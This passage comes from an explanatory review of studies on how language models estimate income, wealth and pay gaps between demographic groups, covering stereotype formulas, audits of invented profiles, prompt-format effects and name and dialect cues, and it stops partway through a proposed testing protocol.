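Huang and colleagues show that leading models can handle a household's finances sensibly without special training, so it is risky to generalise from the poor scores of 2025. But the task gives the model the household's current wealth, so a model could forecast well without knowing what is typical for white women or renters, or the median net worth of Black households. To test whether models know such figures, researchers would have to leave out the household's financial history and give only its group.

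Small models can evidently learn from survey data, although the attempt to teach them through stories failed. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 100,000 survey records from the 18 tasks that involved no policy change or economic shock. On the numerical tasks among these, the model's relative error fell from 1.14 to 1.00, and averaging 16 forecasts per household reduced it to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1. This training used 40 times as many examples as each of the story experiments, and the examples had the same form as the test questions. Small models may therefore need far more data than the story experiments provided, in the form in which they will have to use it.

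### Knowing a figure and using it

GPT-4o mini's two results on income come from the same people and the same ten facts. Its calibration error was 5 percentage points when it stated a probability and 24 points when it chose a letter. The model had the information in both cases but gave good estimates only as probabilities. A researcher who had used only the letters would have greatly underestimated how much information it had.

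Asking a model to invent profiles is even less like asking it directly for probabilities. In Daniel Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini almost never labelled anyone upper-class. The good calibration result doesn't prove that the model knew how many Americans are rich, because an income of $50,000 is far below most people's idea of upper-class. But it does make ignorance of incomes a less convincing explanation for how rarely the model used the label.

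Newer models also favour the most common outcome. In one HouseholdBench task, the models had to predict whether unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later. Half of the people were, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted it for 94 to 100 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer in every case on five of the nine tasks with categorical answers. As with class labels, these predictions may be best guesses about each person, so they don't show that the models were wrong about how many unemployed people find work in a month.

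A search tool or a table in the prompt can supply a figure that a model lacks, but if the model has the figure and doesn't apply it, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o, more information may not help. The city that needs 1,000 realistic residents to test its aid website could avoid both problems by taking the class shares from a survey, having an ordinary program randomly assign classes to residents in those proportions, and using the language model only to write the descriptions.

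## Do models exaggerate, shrink or reverse real gaps?

In 2025, the median income of Black households in the United States was $31,950 lower than that of white households. A model that estimated the difference at $50,000 would exaggerate the gap, one that estimated it at $10,000 would shrink it, and one that estimated a higher income for Black households would reverse it. Researchers have found all three errors in language models, sometimes in the same model.

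### A formula for exaggeration

In *Stereotypes*, the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) give a formula for how people exaggerate differences between groups. The formula assumes that people judge a group by the traits that set it apart from another group, even if those traits are rare. Their example is the belief that Floridians are elderly. Only about 17 percent of Florida's residents are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44. But the over-65s are the age group whose share differs most between Florida and the rest of the country, so they come to mind first.

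In one version of the theory, people adjust the true share of each type by how distinctive it is:

perceived share ∝ true share × (true share / share in the comparison group)^θ

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The power θ is zero for someone with accurate beliefs and higher for someone who relies more on distinctive traits. The table applies the formula with θ = 1 to the class shares that Daniel Wang and colleagues used as their reference.

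| Class | Black, true | Black, perceived | White, true | White, perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 45% | 67% | 24% | 10% |
| Middle | 46% | 30% | 55% | 52% |
| Upper | 9% | 3% | 21% | 38% |

The gap in the lower-class share grows from 21 points to 57. Psychologists say such a belief has a kernel of truth, because it gets the direction of the gap right but exaggerates its size.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the theory by showing 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In one version, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other, the boys' green shirts were changed to blue, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. Purple was the most common colour in both groups in both versions, but the share of people who wrongly picked the other colour as the most common rose from 35 to 46 percent.

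For averages, such as mean income, the theory gives a simpler formula:

perceived mean of A = (1 + γ) × true mean of A − γ × true mean of B

The number γ (gamma) measures how far the belief pushes group A away from group B. The same rule with the letters swapped gives the perceived mean of B. Subtracting one from the other gives the perceived gap:

[(1 + γ)A − γB] − [(1 + γ)B − γA] = (1 + 2γ) × (A − B)

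The perceived gap is therefore 1 + 2γ times the real one. If γ is 0.25 and we use official median household incomes in place of means, the perceived income is $51,993 for Black households and $99,918 for white households. The perceived gap is then $47,925, which is 1.5 times the real gap of $31,950.

Bordalo and colleagues derive the formula only for positive γ, because their theory is about exaggeration. The arithmetic also works for negative values, so γ can describe a model that understates a gap. If the model gives both groups the same figure, then 1 + 2γ = 0, so γ = −0.5.

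| Model's gap divided by the measured gap | γ | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | Above 0 | Exaggeration |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between −0.5 and 0 | Compression |
| 0 | −0.5 | Complete compression |
| Less than 0 | Below −0.5 | Reversal |

The formula is an approximation for fairly similar groups, and it doesn't work for wealth. With γ at 0.25, it changes the median Black net worth from $36,800 to −$37,025. It also can't describe a model that makes both groups too rich or too poor, because it keeps the midpoint between them fixed.

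γ also becomes meaningless when the real gap is close to zero. When prompts stated the person's race, GPT-4o mini doubled the gap in the lower-class share between Hispanic and white people, from 19 points to 38, and shrank the gap between Black and white people from 21 points to 14. It turned a 2-point gap between Black and Hispanic people into a 24-point gap in the opposite direction, which gives a γ of −6.5. The direction of that error is informative, but the size of γ mostly comes from dividing by a very small gap.

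### Political stereotypes

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, used the formula to test six language models on American politics. They took ten questions from a long-running election survey, such as whether health insurance should be public or private, most of them answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The true means came from Democrats' and Republicans' own answers. The researchers asked the models to place each party on the same scale and compared the results with human respondents' guesses.

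The average γ was 0.44 for the human guesses and ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If the same γ applied to both parties, people saw a gap 1.9 times the real one, and the models' gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 times the real one. The results varied widely from question to question, so they are weak evidence about which model exaggerates most. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, γ was between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of the models and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B, which would shrink the gap to about a third of its real size.

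*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in word associations. Real people's answers overlapped heavily between social groups, but the answers models gave for those groups were sharply separate.

Neither study was about money, and a model that exaggerates political differences may not exaggerate differences in pay. In the largest comparison of salaries invented by models with official ones, the models' pay gaps were smaller than the official gaps.

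### An audit of invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues had four models invent American workers in 41 occupations, from housekeeper to chief executive. The models were GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. The prompt asked for a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography. The researchers sent each request separately, so a model could not balance one profile against another. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which provided 1,000 per occupation. That makes about 1.27 million profiles, although the reported total is more than 1.5 million. They compared the profiles with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023.

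The models produced much less variety than exists in the real workforce. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99 percent of workers and Gemini for 89 percent. Gemini came close to the real variety in race overall, but it made 99.9 percent of housekeepers and 96 percent of cooks Hispanic.

The models did not always give an occupation its stereotypical gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers were women where most real workers are men, or the reverse. In 20 of those 27, a mostly male occupation became mostly female. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini also made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in reality, and 78 percent of engineers, compared with 15 percent.

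Van der Linden and colleagues then separated two kinds of error. A uniform shift raises or lowers a group's share across occupations. Exaggeration makes the share too high where the group is already common and too low where it is rare. For each group, they fitted a curve to the 41 occupations:

logit(model's share) = α + β × (official share − median official share)

In the median occupation, the last term is zero, so the model's share depends only on α. For women, α was −0.85, which corresponds to a share of 30 percent. The official share was about 36 percent, so the shift was −6 percentage points. The steepness of the curve, β, shows whether the model's share rises faster than the official share as a group becomes more common.

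The table gives the results for all four models together, in percentage points.

| Group | Average difference from official share | Shift in the median occupation | Pattern across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32 | Exaggeration |
| Black | −9 | −11 | Suppression in most occupations |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9 | Exaggeration |
| Asian | +12 | +3 | Exaggeration |

In the median occupation, about 11 percent of real workers were Black, but the models' share was below 1 percent according to the fitted curve. Black workers appeared in the models' output mainly in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver for GPT-4. The curve is flat because Black workers are missing from most occupations in that output, so its flatness doesn't show a reduction in stereotyping.

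Double counting in the official figures probably explains part of the shortfall of white workers. Those figures count a Hispanic white worker in both groups, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1 percent of workers. If the official figures and the models had both counted each worker once, the four average differences would add up to roughly zero. They add up to −11, so the overlap may account for about a third of the 31-point shortfall.

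The combined results also hide disagreements between the models. In the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all had slightly too few Asian workers, while Gemini had 13 percentage points too many. A few occupations pushed up the average, including biologists, where Mistral's Asian share was 87 points too high, and librarians, where DeepSeek's was 82 points too high. For women, the combined shift was −6 points, but three of the four models had shifts of +7 to +11 points.

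### Equal pay within a job

The models were fairly accurate about which jobs pay more. The rank correlation between their median salaries and the official ones ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With 41 occupations, chance would almost never produce a correlation that high.

The models were much less accurate about the pay of the highest earners. The median salary for invented chief executives was 2.32 times the official figure in GPT-4 and 15.25 times in Gemini. One possible reason is that "CEO" suggests the head of a large corporation, while the official category includes people who run small firms.

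When a model overestimates pay overall, it can exaggerate a gap in dollars while shrinking it in relative terms. Suppose male chief executives really earn $150,000 and female ones $120,000, and a model estimates $300,000 and $250,000. The gap grows from $30,000 to $50,000, but women's pay rises from 80 to 83 percent of men's.

The models almost eliminated the pay gap between men and women in the same occupation. In the official figures, the median gap across occupations was $7,592 in men's favour. In the models' answers, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini, although a caption in the same paper gives zero for all four. Male software developers, for example, actually earned about $14,000 more than female ones, but three of the models gave both the same salary. On the scale above, a gap of zero corresponds to a γ of −0.5 and a gap of $750 to about −0.45.

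This comparison leaves out many of the most stereotyped occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published earnings for both sexes in only 25 of the 41 occupations, and a model that makes every truck driver a man provides no female salary to compare. Between 11 and 24 occupations remained, depending on the model. Some of those occupations may have gaps even when the median gap is zero.

The gap may have disappeared because the models learned to treat men and women alike, or because they repeated a standard salary for each job. A model that gives every nurse $80,000 has no pay gap between men and women, but also none between new and experienced nurses. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models treat salary largely as a property of the occupation, which fits either explanation. Comparing the salaries the models give younger and older workers in the same job would help to distinguish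 the two.

The official gap within an occupation also doesn't measure unequal pay for identical people, because men and women with the same job title can differ in experience, employer and speciality. 中国侨网's *美国家庭收入中位数升至8.75万美元，创历史新高，亚裔家庭遥遥领先* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the census results, puts women's full-time earnings at 83.9 percent of men's in 2025, up from 80.6 percent in 2024. This national gap reflects differences between jobs as well, so it is the wrong benchmark for matched résumés like those in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

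### Unequal sorting between jobs

A model can pay everyone in a job equally and still give one group a much lower average income, because it puts more of that group's members in badly paid jobs. The gap between groups A and B has two parts:

total gap = Σ (A's share in the job − B's share in the job) × average pay in the job + Σ (average of the two shares) × pay gap within the job

Here, a group's share in a job is the proportion of the group's members who do that job, and average pay is the midpoint between the two groups' pay. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from sorting, meaning that the groups work in different jobs, and the second is the part that comes from unequal pay within jobs. The four models shrank the typical pay gap between men and women in the same job to nearly zero, but they often exaggerated the sorting of racial groups. All four overstated the percentage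 of housekeepers who are Hispanic, by about 48 percentage points on average.

Suppose an economy has 100 housekeepers, who each earn $35,000, and 100 biologists, who each earn $85,000. Fifty of the housekeepers and 10 of the biologists are Hispanic. A model portrays 98 of the housekeepers and 2 of the biologists as Hispanic, and it gets every salary right.

| | Average pay, Hispanic workers | Average pay, other workers | Gap |
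|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | $43,333 | $67,143 | $23,810 |
| Model | $36,000 | $84,000 | $48,000 |

The model doubles the income gap between the groups, even though within each version everyone in the same job earns the same. An audit that compared pay only within jobs would not detect the larger gap.

For women, sorting could work in the opposite direction. Gemini generated many female engineers and software developers, which would raise the average pay of its women, while all-male truck drivers and construction workers would lower the average for men. The overall gap could shrink or reverse. Van der Linden and colleagues do not report average pay across all jobs, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown. Calculating it would also require weighting each job by its number of workers, because the models generated as many biologists as truck drivers, and the United States has far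 more truck drivers.

In their study of Indian job advertisements, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi could separate the sorting of women and men into different jobs from pay differences between similar jobs. Overall, Llama 3.1 favoured women for jobs with lower advertised pay. Among jobs in the same state and occupation, the gap reversed, and the model favoured women for the higher-paid jobs. That gap disappeared once the researchers also accounted for job type, because the model chose women more often for full-time posts than for internships or part-time work.

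The cut-off for choosing a candidate can matter just as much. When it was adjusted so that Ministral chose women for half of the jobs, the women's jobs paid far less than the men's. Without the adjustment, the few jobs for which Ministral chose a woman advertised about 22 percent more pay than the others. Reporting only the unadjusted result would make the model appear to steer women towards high pay and would leave out that it almost never picks them.

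### Ranking groups by PAR and by income

The poverty association ratio (PAR) can only show whether a model ranks groups in the same order as the statistics. It can't provide a value of γ because it isn't an amount of money. The comparison below uses Falcon and Llama 2, the two models in which Arzaghi and colleagues found large differences between races. Both are from 2023, so the result is more about the method than about current models.

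| Group | Median household income, 2025 | Median household net worth, 2025 | Falcon PAR | Llama 2 PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $59,980 | $36,800 | Above neutral | Above neutral |
| Hispanic or Latino | $73,260 | $79,600 | Above neutral | 0.861 |
| White | $91,930 | $332,100 | 0.234 | 0.270 |
| Asian | $126,300 | $677,600 | 0.493 | Near neutral |

The neutral level was 0.596 in Falcon and 0.602 in Llama 2. Arzaghi and colleagues give some values only in a chart, but Falcon's figure for "Asian" can be calculated from their results for combined terms. "Separated Asian man" had a PAR of 0.597, which was 0.104 higher than "Asian" alone, so the figure for "Asian" was 0.493.

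The four groups rank in the same order by income and by net worth. The two lowest groups were also in the same order when the models came out. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, Black households had the lowest median income in 2023 ($56,490), followed by Hispanic households ($65,540).

Both models rank Black and Latino people as poorer than white and Asian people, which matches the statistics. But both models link wealth much more strongly with white people than with Asian people, even though Asian households have twice the median net worth of white households. Llama 2 also reverses the order of the two poorer groups, because "Latino" had the highest PAR of any race.

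The rank correlation puts a number on this:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. Llama 2 ranks each of the four groups one place away from its official position, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Falcon's correlation is 0.8 if it ranks Black people as poorer than Latino people, and 0.6 if it does not.

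In BERT, "Latino" had the lowest PAR of any race, which would count as a reversal, but the differences between races were too small for the ranking to mean much.

The best benchmark for religion available when these models were trained was the 2014 edition of the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study. It found that 44 percent of Jewish adults in the United States had household incomes of at least $100,000, as did 36 percent of Hindus and 20 percent of Muslims, compared with 19 percent of all adults.

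| Group | Income of $100,000 or more | Falcon PAR | Llama 2 PAR | GPT-2 PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 44% | 0.415 | 0.433 | Near neutral |
| Hindu | 36% | Near neutral | Near neutral | 0.662 |
| Muslim | 20% | 0.720 | 0.742 | Below 0.662 |

Falcon and Llama 2 put these three groups in the same order as the survey, but the gaps between them are misleading. American Hindus were almost twice as likely as other adults to have a high income, yet both models' results for "Hindu" were much like those for "these people". American Muslims were about as likely as the average adult to have a high income, but of all the religious groups, both models linked Muslims most strongly with poverty. GPT-2 linked Hindus most strongly with poverty, which reverses the American order.

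These mismatches are errors only if the prompts are about the United States, but the templates do not name a country. Most Hindus live in India and most Asian people live in Asia, where average incomes are much lower than in the United States. A PAR near the neutral level could be too high for Indian Americans and too low for people in India.

Even without this problem, the rankings would be weak evidence because they cover so few groups. Four races can be ranked in 24 orders, and five of those have a correlation of 0.6 or more with the official order. A model that ranked the races at random would therefore do at least as well as Llama 2 about 21 percent of the time, and would match the official order perfectly once in 24 attempts on average. For three religions, the chance of a perfect match is one in six. The agreement between Falcon and Llama 2 adds little, since both learned from large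 collections of web text and may have picked up the same patterns.

With so few groups, disagreement is also weak evidence. Putting one pair of neighbouring groups, white and Asian people, in the correct order would have raised Llama 2's correlation from 0.6 to 0.8.

A better test would use many more groups. The American Community Survey gives household incomes for dozens of national origins, including Indian, Filipino, Mexican and Cuban Americans. With 40 groups, a correlation of about 0.31 would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with about 0.65 for ten groups. The prompts should name the United States. They should also ask for an income in dollars, not just a description, so that researchers could calculate the size of each gap as well as the order of the groups.

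## Do different ways of asking give the same answer?

Suppose a model says, when asked directly, that Hispanic households earn less than white households. If this is a stable belief, the gap should also appear when the model picks from a list of income bands, writes a film script about a family, or reads a loan application signed with a Spanish surname. Several research teams have varied the question in similar ways, but most of them studied gender, jobs or education instead of income.

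### Answer letters and answer order

The oldest of these tests uses census questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took their 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. One asked about income, and for that question they sorted the dollar amounts into bands. They measured the models' preference for whichever answer was labelled A as follows:

A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders of the answers − 1 / number of answers

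A model that picks A 80 percent of the time on a two-answer question, whatever A stands for, has an A-bias of 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5). All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2's answers could imply a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which answer was listed first.

The researchers then shuffled the letters separately from the positions and found that the letter usually mattered more than the position. They suspected that models favour the label A because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common at the start of a sentence, small models preferred I. Using labels such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the models' preference for particular letters but strengthened their preference for particular positions.

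Lists of income bands usually start with the lowest, so a model's preference for option A can look like an association with poverty. Averaging over different orders corrects this, but it can't recover the information lost when the model picks A regardless of the group. Suppose a model has learned that 30 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2 are in the lowest of five bands. It uses this information for 60 percent of its answers and picks A for the other 40 percent.

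| | Group 1 in lowest band | Group 2 in lowest band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has learned | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Lowest band always labelled A | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| Average over all orders | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

Reordering brings the percentages back to a plausible level, but the gap between the groups is still 40 percent too small. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model itself understates the gap.

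After this correction, the researchers compared each model's answers with the census and with a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability. GPT-4 resembled the census more than any other model did, yet it was closer to the census than to the uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ model's share × ln(model's share / reference share)

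Suppose 95 percent of people answer "no" to a question and a model assigns 70 percent to "no". The model's divergence is 0.32 from the real answers and 0.08 from an even split, so it counts as closer to the even split even though it correctly favors "no". On the question about sex, where the real answers are almost even, a model that split its answers exactly in half would also count as closer to the even split, despite being nearly right. The 6 out of 25 result therefore makes GPT-4 look somewhat less informed than it was, and it comes from a 2023 model.

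The researchers repeated the test on the open-weight models with eight other prompts. Some named the survey, one told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household, and another changed "this person's sex" to "your sex". The results hardly changed. This stability isn't evidence of a belief, because a model that ignores the content of a question will give the same even answer however it is worded.

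Evenly spread answers can also give a false impression of which groups a model resembles. An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues found that models reflected the opinions of widowed people poorly and that base models were closest to groups such as people on lower incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that in the surveys used in that study, lower-income people's answers were the most evenly spread of any income group's, while widowed people's were the least evenly spread of any marital group's. A model that splits its answers evenly will therefore match lower-income people better than widowed people, even if it has learned nothing about either group.

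In a last experiment, the models filled in whole questionnaires, with each answer added to the prompt before the next question. Most models produced 100,000 invented respondents, and GPT-4 produced 500. A simple classifier could tell the invented respondents from real ones more than 90 percent of the time. A few odd combinations of age, schooling and marital status might have been enough for the classifier to do this, so the result doesn't show that the incomes were wrong.

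### Asking a question and asking for a script

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that answers a question about a job accurately also writes about that job accurately. They first surveyed 695 people through Facebook (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States), asking who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country. The roles included 12 occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and 10 domestic tasks, such as caring for the elderly. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

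For the 12 occupations, the American survey answers correlated at 0.95 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, despite the tiny sample. The Indian answers correlated at only 0.42 with official figures, but at 0.89 for the five occupations in the formal sector. Most of the mismatch came from informal work, where official surveys undercount women, so the Indian answers may be the better benchmark for informal occupations.

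Eight models then did two tasks. Five were general models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, and three were versions adapted to India, Kenya or Nigeria. In the first task, they answered the survey question in their own words. In the second, they wrote material for a film, podcast, video or image about, for example, an Indian person working as a cook. The prompt never mentioned gender, and the researchers recorded the gender of the main character.

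When asked directly, the five general models gave answers that correlated with local opinion at 0.81 on average. When the models wrote scripts and other media, the correlation fell by about 0.23, averaged over all eight models. Their output also shifted towards men by 0.72 on the scale from −2 to +2 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). Changing the task changed the results more than switching between any two of the models, nationalities or languages.

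Part of the shift comes from the scoring. A main character is scored −2, 0 or +2, while a direct answer can also be scored −1 or +1. When the researchers converted the direct answers to the same three values, about three quarters of the shift remained, but this remaining shift was only marginally significant under their strictest test.

The general models' direct answers implied that 16 percent of cooks are men, but 79 percent of the cooks in their scripts were men. Across all 22 roles, the male share rose from 44 percent in direct answers to 66 percent in scripts. A preference for the likeliest answer can't explain this rise. If a model had learned that most cooks are women and always cast the likelier sex, every cook in its scripts would be a woman. Kazemi and colleagues note that men make up about 75 percent of characters in film and television, which suggests that the models learned whom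 scripts usually feature as well as who holds the jobs.

The size of the shift also depended on the language of the prompt. In English, the shift was small and not significant for India, Kenya and Nigeria. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and in Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages, and about twice as large in Swahili. Prompting in Hausa, also spoken in Nigeria, did not increase it. The only model that shifted towards women was a Swahili model trained largely on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers.

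Simple instructions did not fix the problem. Without them, the correlation between GPT-5.1's scripts and local opinion was 0.45. When told to include a balance of genders, GPT-5.1 overrepresented women, which lowered the correlation to −0.22. Telling models to match the real demographics of the job avoided this but did not reliably improve the results.

The study is about gender and jobs, so neither the direction nor the size of the shift it found applies to money. Scripts might portray every group as richer, because films often feature wealthy people, or some groups as poorer, because so many films about them deal with hardship. A researcher could easily adapt the design to test this by asking a model what Hispanic households in Texas typically earn, having it write scripts about Hispanic families there, and comparing the incomes. The finding about language also suggests that results from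 testing a model in English may not hold for users who write in Spanish.

Even two kinds of open generation can give different results. The four models that Van der Linden and colleagues tested made most American chefs women when filling in short profiles, whereas most cooks in the scripts were men. The countries, models and exact jobs also differ, so the format may not be the only cause, but a result from one writing task is still weak evidence about another.

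### Answering as a member and answering about the group

A researcher can tell a model "You are a widow" and ask about its income, or ask it what widows would say about theirs. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* compared the two approaches using inkblots and abstract paintings, which have no established meaning for any group. For each picture, people and two models named three objects, three concepts and a feeling. They either gave their own associations, with the models playing a member of a group, or predicted what members of each group would say.

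A language model then guessed the group from the words alone. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini guessed correctly.

| Groups compared | People, own answers | People, predictions | GPT-4o mini, as a member | GPT-4o mini, predictions | Llama 3.2, as a member | Llama 3.2, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 90.4% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
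| Women and men | 53.8% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 84.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 99.9% | 80.9% | 97.2% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 65.0% | 85.7% |

People's own answers barely differed between groups, but their predictions for each group did, and the models' predictions differed far more. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same associations when answering as a man and as a woman, but predicted that men and women would see quite different things.

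Two features of the experiment widen these gaps. The prediction task began with a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, which encouraged everyone to invent some. The models also repeated themselves more than people did, and repetition makes groups easier to tell apart even when the difference is small. Repetition can't fully explain the gaps, though, because GPT-4o mini's answers as a man and as a woman were also repetitive but almost impossible to tell apart.

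Real incomes differ between groups, so a model that predicts different incomes for them isn't necessarily wrong. But the size of the predicted gap may depend on the prompt. "You are a Black woman in Ohio. What do you earn?" could produce a smaller gap than "What would Black women in Ohio say they earn?", because the two prompts measure different things. A researcher who used only one of them could conclude that the model understates the real gap or that it exaggerates it, depending on which they chose. Asking for the group's median income is a third question, and the only one of the three with an official answer.

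### Dialect as a cue

A model can also infer a group from the way someone writes. Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

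The models assigned significantly less prestigious jobs to the writers of African American English. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots more acceptable to users, widened the gap between the models' explicit statements about African Americans and their associations with the dialect. Direct questions about Black people alone would not have revealed the prejudice.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on both names and dialect. For the names test, Törnberg inserted 200 first names into 211 short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. For the dialect test, the models read matched pairs of short texts, such as self-introductions, with one text in each dialect.

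The two cues led to opposite results on employment. Every model was more likely to call a person hireable when the name was typical of Black Americans, by 3 percentage points on average, but less likely when the text was in African American English, by about 31 points. The models were also 69 points less likely to describe the writer of such text as educated. Törnberg suggests that companies have corrected the bias that is easiest to detect, since anyone can swap a name on a résumé. An employer who tested a model only with names might conclude that it favours Black applicants.

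In the result most directly about money, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to describe a person as poor if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a white one. The average difference was only 2.2 points, and it was statistically significant in just one model. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, at least 18 of 19 would lean this way about once in 26,000 times. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the models learned from similar text and Törnberg examined 39 questions for each of four minority groups.

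The dialect gaps are much larger, but they may not be only about race. Many Black Americans with well-paid jobs write in Standard American English at work, so an introduction in dialect could suggest a social class or an informal setting as well as a race. The judgment is still unfair to the writer, but the 31 points don't measure how the models treat Black people in general.

Naming a race sometimes makes models more careful, but *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt said that a person spoke a dialect than when the person's text was in dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in African American English less favourably when given one tweet at a time, and the bias grew when they compared two side by side. A study that asks a model which of two people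 is poorer may therefore find a wider gap than one that asks about each person separately.

Some evidence suggests that associations can hold when the method changes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested attitudes to Straattaal, a style of urban Dutch that draws on several immigrant languages. Direct and indirect measures agreed more closely in language models than in people. But the strength and even the direction of the associations varied between models and prompts, so the agreement doesn't justify testing a single model with a single prompt.

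### Names signal class as well as race

The class labels that Wang and colleagues collected changed when a name replaced a stated race. A name can suggest more than the group a researcher has in mind, as with the white names that models took to be Jewish, and models sometimes fail to recognize that group at all.

Models can miss even an explicit cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked three models to infer a user's race from prompts with different cues. When the prompt explicitly stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black more than 99 percent of the time, but OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so only 65 percent of the time.

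Names can give misleading results even when the model recognises the group every time, because they also signal parents' education and income. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis on first names in the United States, which found that, within a racial group, people associate a name less strongly with that race if it is common among highly educated mothers. A researcher who picks the most recognisably Black names will therefore tend to pick names from less educated families.

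*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked what race and social status models infer from the names it uses. The models identified the intended race almost every time, and the status they inferred varied with race. The researchers conclude that any gap they find reflects everything a name suggests, including race, status and familiarity.

Suppose a model invents these incomes for people with four kinds of name:

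| | Names common among highly educated mothers | Names common among less educated mothers |
|---|---|---|
| White | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Black | $90,000 | $70,000 |

Comparing names at the same level of education gives a racial gap of $10,000. A study that happened to use white names from the first column and Black names from the second would report a gap of $30,000, two thirds of which would be due to class.

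Names also help predict where people live. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer the race of American voters from their names and counties, and checked the answers against the race voters reported when they registered. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8 percent of a Florida sample with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The best version of the standard method, which combines names with the racial make-up of the area, was right for 78.0 percent.

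The errors were related to neighbourhood income. In North Carolina, each extra $10,000 in a neighbourhood's median household income raised the odds of a Black voter being labelled White by 18 percent with the standard method and 7 percent with Gemini. The relationship was also weaker with Gemini in Alabama and South Carolina, but not in Florida. For Hispanic voters in North Carolina, Gemini's figure was 18 percent, no better than the standard method's. Dasanaike attributes this to Hispanic people with white-sounding names actually living in wealthier areas.

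This can distort any comparison with official figures, because researchers usually choose names that clearly signal a group, while the official median covers everyone in the group. Suppose 70 percent of Hispanic households have distinctive names and an average income of $70,000, while the other 30 percent average $90,000. The average for all Hispanic households is then $76,000. A model that gave people with distinctive names an income of $70,000 would be right about them but would appear to underestimate Hispanic incomes by $6,000. The size of this effect is unknown, because Dasanaike measured the income of neighbourhoods and not of the voters themselves. For Asian voters, the odds of this mistake did not rise with neighbourhood income, so the same correction would not suit every group.

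### A protocol for a comparison

The following steps would make a comparison with official income figures harder to overturn by changing the question.

1. Choose the official figure before testing and put its definition in the prompt. "Median household income before tax in the United States in 2025" specifies the unit, the country and the year. "Hispanic people's income" leaves all of them open.

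2. Ask in at least three formats: a direct question about the median, a stated probability that a household's income is above a given amount, and invented households with incomes in dollars. Use the languages in which people will use the model.

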